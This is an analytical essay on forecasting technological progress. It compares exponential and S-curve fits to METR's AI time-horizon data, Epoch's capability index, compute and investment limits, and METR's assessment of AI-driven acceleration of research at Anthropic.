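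Technologies improve faster than national economies grow, but their progress also fluctuates more. By Farmer and Lafond's rule of thumb, if a technology's cost has been halving every year, the yearly drop in its natural logarithm should average 0.69, with a standard deviation of about 0.55. If the rate of improvement halved, it would take about ten years for the shift to reach twice its standard error, even for a forecaster who knew the old rate exactly. Some performance measures are much steadier, but for the rest, a breakpoint test is more useful for confirming an old slowdown than for detecting a new one.

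### Whether a successor is catching up

A list of possible successors is more useful if it includes how fast each is improving, because the current method may still be improving. Suppose a candidate is three doublings behind but doubles every year, while the current method doubles every two years. The candidate gains half a doubling a year and should catch up in six years. Someone who ignored the current method's progress would expect that to take three.

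This mistake contributed to the failed forecasts for lithography, where X-ray machines had to catch up with optical ones that kept improving. So naming a successor is weak evidence that it will arrive on time. The rate is also hardest to measure for the newest candidates, because they have very few performance readings.

#### Estimating rates from patents

Patent data can help avoid this problem. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) started from the idea that fast-improving technologies build on inventions at the centre of the patent citation network. Their best predictor of a technology's improvement rate was the centrality of the patents it cites, measured by how many chains of citations pass through them. They corrected for chance by comparing the real network with 1,000 randomly rearranged versions.

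To test the method, Triulzi and colleagues fitted it to a random half of 30 technologies, predicted the rates of the others, and repeated the exercise with different halves. Centrality accounted for 64% of the variation in improvement rates. The dataset that Triulzi and Magee published shows how large the individual errors can be:

| Technology | Measured growth rate | Rate estimated from patents |
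|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 43% | 45% |
| Wind turbines | 9% | 7% |
| Solar panels | 10% | 16% |
| Genome sequencing | 29% | 12% |
| Electronic computation | 33% | 102% |

The estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 technologies. This probably overstates the method's accuracy, because all 30 were used to set the final formula. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020, journal version 2021), by Singh, Triulzi and Magee, applied the method to 1,757 technologies covering almost the whole American patent system. Nearly all of them lack a long performance record, so their estimates can't be checked directly.

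The method can estimate roughly how fast a new technology is likely to improve, but it cannot detect a slowdown because it gives each technology one average rate. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) described an earlier version as useful for more than ten years ahead, but that claim also concerns typical rates, not turning points. An error of a factor of two is as large as a halving of the growth rate, so an estimate below the recent trend could be due to error rather than a slowdown.

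The measured rates also do not reflect plateaus, because Triulzi and Magee calculated them only from record-breaking readings. A technology that stops setting records adds no further points to the fit, so its measured rate stays where it was before the plateau.

### Whether buyers still pay for more

Engineers may stop improving a technology long before it reaches a physical limit if no one will buy the improved version. One way to measure demand is to compare the prices of the newest version and the previous one. If customers used to pay 50% more for twice the performance and now pay only 5% more, manufacturers have less reason to fund the next doubling. For technologies that governments buy, the size of development contracts is a better guide.

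Demand can remain strong even when a market is full, as Woo and Magee's results showed. A shrinking price premium can also be misleading, because competition lowers it even when buyers still value the improvement. Buyers may also want something else from the same technology, so the forecaster has to assess demand for the particular measure being forecast.

### Combining the two stances

These signs will seldom all agree, but a forecaster can give weight to both extrapolation and saturation. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every year, and the evidence leads a forecaster to assign a 70% chance to continued doubling and a 30% chance to an immediate halving of the growth rate. After three years, the quantity will be 8 times its present level (2³) in the first case and about 2.8 times (2^1.5) in the second.

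The median forecast is 8, because continued doubling has more than half the probability. The geometric mean, which averages the growth rates, is

8^0.7 × 2.8^0.3 ≈ 5.9

The median stays the same until the probability of a slowdown passes 50%, then drops abruptly to 2.8. The geometric mean changes smoothly, but neither scenario produces 5.9. Someone deciding how large a factory to build should therefore plan for both outcomes instead of relying on a single number.

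Bayes' rule shows how much a new observation should change the weights. The forecaster multiplies each scenario's probability by how likely that scenario made the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the quantity grows by a factor of 1.5 in the next year, which is 0.58 doublings. Continued growth predicted 1 doubling and the slowdown predicted 0.5. If yearly growth normally varies by about 0.3 doublings around its underlying rate, and the variation follows a bell curve, the slowdown made this result about 2.5 times as likely:

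probability of a slowdown = (0.3 × 2.5) ÷ (0.3 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 52%

The median forecast for growth over the following three years falls from 8-fold to 2.8-fold, but the geometric mean falls only from 5.9-fold to 4.7-fold. If the quantity had doubled again instead, the probability of a slowdown would have dropped to about 10%.

These large changes depend on fairly steady data. Farmer and Lafond's rule implies fluctuations of about 0.8 doublings a year for a technology improving this fast. With fluctuations that large, the same disappointing result would raise the probability of a slowdown only from 30% to 33%. The forecaster must also avoid counting evidence twice. If a weak year has already lowered the result of a breakpoint test, the forecaster should not count it again as a new observation.

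### Why the horizon matters

The same uncertainty matters much more over a long horizon. The table extends the example, with all figures as multiples of the present level.

| Years ahead | Doubling continues | Growth rate halves now | Geometric mean with 70% and 30% weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 362 |

If the growth rate has halved, a forecast that extrapolates the old rate will be 41% too high after one year, twice the true value after two years and 32 times the true value after ten. A longer horizon also leaves more time for a slowdown to begin.

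Extrapolation is therefore much safer over one or two doublings than over ten, and how long a doubling takes depends on the technology. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but for all except five of their technologies, costs halved at most about twice in that time. A quantity that doubles every year changes by the same factor in two years, so their result gives little support for extrapolating it over a decade.

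## Curves fitted to AI capability and how their forecasts fared

The best-known measure of AI progress doubles in well under a year, so the choice between an exponential and an S-curve affects even short-term forecasts. Some of the first fits are now old enough to check against later AI models.

### From task results to a doubling time

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the AI itself works. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, which ranged from picking out the right file in a few seconds to projects lasting a working day or more. They timed professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. They then had each AI model try each task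 about eight times, and fitted a formula that can be written as

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the model should succeed on 82% of ten-minute tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. This S-curve relates success to task length and involves no assumption about progress over time.

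Kwa and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line by least squares. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for its o3, released in April 2025. That is nearly twelve doublings in just over six years.

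A forecast depends far more on the curve's slope than on its level. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, a one-month horizon (167 working hours) arrives about 4.8 years after o1. Halving o1's horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years.

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and expanded the set to 228. The table shows how the doubling time depends on the task set and the starting year.

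| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On a logarithmic chart, the series has been bending upwards. The bend is hard to measure because only a handful of leading models date from 2024 or later, and because the new tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The revision cut the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

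### Why METR leaves out the ceiling

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic trend: growth has shown no sign of slowing, and a logistic fitted only to the early part of the curve can give very different ceilings after small changes in the data.

The second reason is sound, and the simulations of early S-curves support it. The first, METR's claim that the logistic fits poorly, is weaker. The problem with a logistic this early is that it adds a ceiling the data cannot determine. Kwa and colleagues make this argument in an appendix. They thought extra parameters would probably overfit, because they had only 12 leading models and a straight line already explained at least 96% of the variation.

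That justifies fitting a curve without a ceiling, but a forecast still has to allow for one. Kwa and colleagues accept this. They calculate a range only about two years wide for when AI will reach a one-month horizon, but they say the range leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from future changes to the trend and from whether their tasks resemble real work.

### A sigmoid that had already bent

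Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, which METR had declined to do, to METR's original results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The best-fitting curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, so by their fit growth was fastest eight months before the preprint, which is dated 9 February 2026.

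The inflection point also gives a rough ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling there. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 that July, so the halfway level was about 100 minutes and the ceiling about 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and did not claim to have shown that progress was levelling off. They said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts of exponential growth were.

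They also proposed a cause. Since OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to reason through a problem at length before answering. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying, or base, model:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each change with a model's release date, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. When both terms follow sigmoids, the base curve reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

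Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error in the horizon itself. The third column shows the square root of that figure, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error | Fitted by minimising or maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes | Squared error in the horizon |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes | Likelihood of the task results |
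| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon |
| Base × reasoning, both splines (flexible curves) | 512 | 23 minutes | Likelihood of the task results |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Likelihood of the task results |

Only the single sigmoid was fitted by minimising the error that the table uses to rank the curves. The product of two exponentials, in the last row, shows how much this matters. It includes METR's single exponential as a special case (γ₂ = 0), so it could not have done worse if both had been fitted to minimise that error. Yet its typical error is three times as large. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is unfair, that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's, and that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

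#### What counts as a large error

Early models hardly matter when errors are measured in minutes. For example, a logistic with a ceiling of 200 minutes and the same inflection date can be drawn through METR's original estimate of 56 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Its early doubling time is about 75 days. This curve puts GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at six seconds, compared with METR's estimate of over five minutes, and GPT-2's in 2019 at a few millionths of a second, compared with two seconds.

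On a logarithmic scale, those misses would rule the curve out. Measured in minutes, however, the GPT-2 miss is only two seconds, and a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts for far more. The sigmoid is in effect fitted to the models of late 2024 and 2025, whose time horizons rose by a fairly steady number of minutes per month. A forecaster might reasonably discard the early models, but would then have perhaps eight readings to estimate three parameters.

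### A slowdown built into the theorem

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about technologies that multiply one another. They simplify the two-part model to a product of k sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced, a time α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ(u) is the logistic 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates of the components add up. The growth rate of σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), so the growth rate of the whole is

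[1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)]

Each bracket is close to 1 well before its component's inflection point and close to 0 well after it. With three widely spaced components, the growth rate is close to the number that have not yet saturated, so it starts near 3, drops to about 2, then to about 1, and ends near 0. On a logarithmic chart, the curve can only bend downwards.

The slowdown is thus an assumption of the model, since the list of components is fixed at the start. In the simplified version, every component also contributes its full growth from the beginning, before anyone has invented it, so reasoning would have been driving progress in 2019 and its arrival in 2024 would have changed nothing. That is hard to reconcile with METR's doubling times, which got shorter. The two-part model fitted to the data avoids this problem because its formula includes a "1 +" term.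 While reasoning is close to zero, its factor stays at 1 and adds no growth, so progress can speed up when reasoning arrives.

In both versions growth stops unless something new is added to the list, as Ge and colleagues say. They think the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, and they leave that question to experts in the field. Kwa and colleagues had raised the related possibility that training models to carry out long sequences of actions gave a one-time boost in 2024 and 2025, but they thought such training was more likely to raise the growth rate.

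### The forecasts against later models

METR has since measured newer models from several companies. The table compares its estimates for three of them, all from Anthropic, with the sigmoid's ceiling and with two exponentials. Both exponentials start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes on the revised tasks. One doubles every seven months, the doubling time that Kwa, West and colleagues reported in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's paper. The other doubles every 143 days, the rate METR measured using models from 2024 only.

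| Model | Sigmoid's ceiling | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 143 days | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 3.3 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.8 hours | 4.3 to 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.3 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.4 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3.3 hours | 3.8 hours | 7.2 hours | At least 16 hours |

The range for Opus 4.5 reflects a correction to METR's January horizon estimate of 320 minutes. In March, METR fixed a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, and the fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 already includes this correction.

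All three forecasts were too low. The sigmoid did badly even though it used data up to November 2025, nine months more than the exponentials had. Extending METR's own long-run trend missed Opus 4.6 by a factor of 3.9, slightly more than the sigmoid's 3.6. Extending the faster recent rate came closest. This goes against the cost hindcasts, which favoured long records over recent bursts, though three related models from one company are a small test.

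Opus 4.5 alone would not have refuted the sigmoid, since METR's 95% range for it ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence, but its estimate is fragile too. METR reports several ways in which a reasonable analyst could have reached a lower number:

- Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public, which a developer could in principle have trained on, cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
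- Other formulas relating success to task length lower recent horizons by up to 35%.
- Allowing for errors in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not exclude anything from no reduction to 60%.

If the first two cuts multiply, they leave about 4.7 hours, still above the sigmoid's ceiling. The third lowers the figure to 3.3 hours, which equals the ceiling. But the cuts probably overlap, in which case they would lower the figure by less. The revised tasks also raise the ceiling. If it rose by 55%, as GPT-5's horizon did, it would be about 5 hours, less than half of Opus 4.6's headline figure.

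METR's horizon estimates can behave oddly near the limit of its task lengths. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

The only figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, given in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). METR added an early version of the model to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks is longer than 30 hours, and when METR revised them, it had timed humans on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. As of early September 2026, the 8 May entry was the last on METR's list of updates.

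The two-part model is largely untested because its forecast differs from METR's only after July 2026, and by then the leading models had become too capable for the tasks to measure. Until then, it underestimated progress, as the long-run exponential did.

Analysts also have to decide how to treat readings above the limit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits a straight line to METR's horizons and omits every model above 16 hours. This excludes unreliable numbers but biases the fit. When a month's models fall on both sides of the cut-off, only the weaker ones are kept, which flattens the line. A series trimmed this way could appear to saturate at 16 hours even if progress continued unchanged.

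### Four shapes that fit equally well

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) asked how much the shape of the curve matters when each shape is fitted the same way. He reanalysed METR's revised results with item-response theory, a statistical method used in exam scoring that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together. Unlike METR's method, his lets two tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It also fits ability and its trend over time in a single step.

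Moss tried four trends in ability: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic, in which growth speeds up; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted the past about equally well, judged by how accurately they predicted success and by a score that estimates performance on unseen results. The table gives his forecast dates for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% ranges.

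| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

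The forecasts from the three curves without a ceiling differ by up to ten months for the first milestone and two and a half years for the second. The S-curve does not reach either milestone. Moss concludes that a forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

This is a fairer case for taking saturation seriously than the error table in Ge and colleagues' paper, because all four trends were scored in the same way against the same results. But it is not evidence that a slowdown has begun. The power law allowed for either speeding up or slowing down, and Moss found that the data favoured no slowing under that model. His straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's figure for recent models.

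A METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to 2019, and guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the four scores ended up even closer together, although longer records usually help to separate curves. The extra years mainly showed that the growth rate had already changed once. Growth was slower before roughly mid-2024 and faster after it, and no single smooth curve fits that visible kink well.

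Moss also argued that METR overstates 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, by roughly tenfold. But a statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Even a tenfold error would shift a forecast by only 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at Moss's rate.

### The easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's chart treats every doubling of task length as an equal increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this with results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. It replaces the assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

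The curve is nearly straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks not used in the fit, the new curves scored better than METR's approach on all 12 measures, and most of the gain came from models whose horizons lie in the flat stretch.

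Leading models crossed this stretch between early 2023 and the end of 2024, but Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that the faster growth of those years was not an artefact of easy tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled to fit the same chart, these estimates almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's method smooths over the flat stretch because it fits a straight line to results from tasks of every length. Its chart therefore tracks ability well, even where the label in minutes is wrong, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend.

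Their finding matters more for the next set of tasks. Difficulty may not keep rising in proportion to task length beyond 30 hours. If it again rises little with length, horizons will jump without much change in ability. If it rises steeply, horizons will level off and look like an S-curve nearing its ceiling.

### An index without natural units

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, measures AI capability over the same years. It also uses item-response theory, but it combines many different tests into one score per model and does not tie the score to human time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this lets it cover a much wider range than METR's tasks but makes its numbers harder to interpret.

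Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at about 126 in March 2023, o1 at 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year.

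This series has kept up its pace over a period that METR's tasks can no longer measure well. But it cannot show whether progress is exponential, because a point on the index has no fixed relation to usefulness. Suppose an index rises from 120 to 130, 140 and 150 in successive years. If usefulness doubles with every ten points, it is growing exponentially. If usefulness is proportional to the score above 100, it rises from 20 to 30, 40 and 50, and its annual growth rate falls from 50% to 25%. If usefulness has a limit, the same scores could come from a technology close to saturation.

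Whether a series appears to accelerate also depends on the scale, because stretching the lower part of an index or squeezing the upper part can straighten any rising series. The speed-up of 2024 is more believable because two measures built from largely different tests changed pace at about the same time. To remove the speed-up from both, a rescaling would need its own bend at exactly the level models had reached that year.

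### People who forecast the same years

Most panels of experts have underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on short-range questions) when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Four years after the tournament, the institute wrote that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

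Even a researcher who followed the trend closely made this error. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, after the first results for Opus 4.6, she wrote that this looked much too low. Her forecast required only a little over two doublings in the 13 months after the Opus 4.5 estimate, close to METR's long-run rate of one every seven months but far slower than the rate since 2024.

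*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. They expected the doubling time to keep shrinking as AI took over more of AI research. They predicted that by mid-2025 the best systems would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The leading models solved about 75% that August. When Kokotajlo and colleagues graded their 2025 predictions, they found that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a development they expected after 12 months would take about 18.

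Progress that year therefore fell short of what *AI 2027* predicted but went well past METR's seven-month trend. The scenario's most consequential forecast, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, is for March 2027.

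## Whether the causes of AI progress can keep growing

Developers train AI models with more computation each year, pay for it with growing revenue and investment, and keep finding methods that get more out of each calculation. If any of these inputs stops growing, progress should slow. But AI can help researchers find better methods, which could speed up progress instead.

### Computation, money, electricity and data

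Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. If computation grows fourfold, the two together are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in computation each year. If growth in computation fell to twofold and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the combined increase would be sixfold, which is 28% slower on a logarithmic scale.

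| Input | Recent growth | Nearest limit | When it might bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times a year | Chips and electricity | Around 2030 |
| Investment by four large companies | 77% in 2026 | What customers and investors will pay | Early 2030s at the latest, at this rate |
| Electricity for the largest training runs | Roughly doubles each year | 1 to 5 gigawatts at one site | Before 2030 at a single site |
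| Human-written text | Datasets grow 2 to 4 times a year | About 300 trillion tokens | 2026 to 2032 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3 times a year | Researchers, and computation for experiments | No agreed date |

Most of these figures come from Epoch AI. Its *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that training computation could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, with electricity and chips as the tightest constraints. For that to happen, companies would still have to decide that the results justified spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

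Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. If their investment kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029, roughly 3% of world output, and $22 trillion in 2032, nearly a fifth of what the world produces today. Growth will therefore have to slow by the early 2030s, though it could slow much sooner if revenue disappoints.

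So far revenue has grown even faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Much of this acceleration may come from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and triples it every year, while the other has 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Continued growth at the current rate depends on Anthropic keeping up its pace now that it is large.

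Electricity supply mainly limits individual sites. Epoch AI expected that a single campus could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. A one-gigawatt site could double its power at most 2.3 times before reaching 5 gigawatts. Developers can avoid this limit by spreading a training run over several sites, but they then have to move large amounts of data between sites.

The limit on training text looks closer. Epoch AI estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable public text. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, trained on about 36 trillion, so the amount used could double only about three more times. But developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they can generate these problems without human writers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capability appeared mainly in programming and mathematics,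 where checking is easy, and may not extend to other work. A shortage of text could therefore slow progress in law or management without slowing it in software.

### The case for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. His argument concerns the cost of scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers began with so little of this training that a millionfold increase at most about doubled the total cost of training, Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Another millionfold increase would multiply that total cost by about a million.

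Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of training computation and grows tenfold every six months, while total training computation grows fourfold a year. After about 17 months, reinforcement learning would use all of the computation. After that, it could grow no faster than the total, so its growth would slow from a hundredfold a year to fourfold.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, makes the same argument and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's Josh You had also forecast in 2025 that growth in this kind of training would soon fall to the overall rate. Ord and Epoch AI therefore disagree mostly about what happens afterwards. If total computation can keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, progress need not slow below its earlier pace. METR's time horizon would take about 14 months to grow from 16 hours to one working month (167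 hours) if it doubled every four months, and about two years if it doubled every seven.

Slower growth in computation could cause a much longer delay. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argued that time horizons grow in proportion to computation, because researchers also need computation to discover better algorithms. They used OpenAI's projections, in which its computation grows more slowly in later years, and found that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the trend implied. Their model assumes that AI cannot make up for the missing computation by doing research itself.

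Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) that public models were still getting better quickly at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. The continued improvement is evidence against forecasts of a slowdown in 2026, but it is too early to test Ord's forecast.

### When AI improves AI

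AI progress could also become faster than exponential, which neither extrapolation nor saturation allows for. This could happen if AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. In some economic models, this process compresses many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

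Better AI has two opposing effects on the growth rate. It adds to the effective amount of research, but it also means that the easier discoveries have already been made. Let A be the quality of AI software. If a 1% rise in A increases research effort by s% and makes the next improvement d% harder, then

growth rate of A = c × A^(s − d)

where c is a constant. Growth speeds up only if s is larger than d, which means that research ability has to improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes a year.

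| s − d | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 42 months | 20 years |

In the first row, the formula produces infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. That cannot happen, so something would have to reduce s or raise d before then. A forecaster can therefore expect both a period of explosive growth and a ceiling in the same technology.

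For computer chips, d was only about 0.2, because each doubling needed about 15% more researchers than the last. Estimates for AI are much less certain. It is also hard to predict s, because it depends on the parts of research that AI cannot speed up. If a team spends half its time waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, making everything else instantaneous would only double its pace.

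A one-time speed-up does not prove that s exceeds d. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research this year, but the next generation of tools adds little. Growth would be faster but would not keep accelerating. To show the feedback loop, researchers would need to see the growth rate rise repeatedly as models improve, after accounting for extra money and computation.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

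The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data between 12 August and 29 October. METR's list of what they received, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computation and staffing, measures of algorithmic efficiency, and about 15 interviews.

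METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Method | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
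|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the second and third rows, which get less notice than the headline. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than its competitors' models.

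The main estimate also depends on a few models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three of them between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at their old rate. Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5.

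A jump would matter because a line drawn across it is steeper than the progress on either side. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an informal reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fit the chart well. Like METR, it found that a jump alone did not. Extrapolating this fit would predict slower progress than extrapolating METR's, but faster progress than the old trend.

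Gaining twice as many index points a year does not necessarily mean making twice as much progress. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. METR warned that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also gave reasons its estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

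#### What caused the speed-up

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

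Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the exact causes would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

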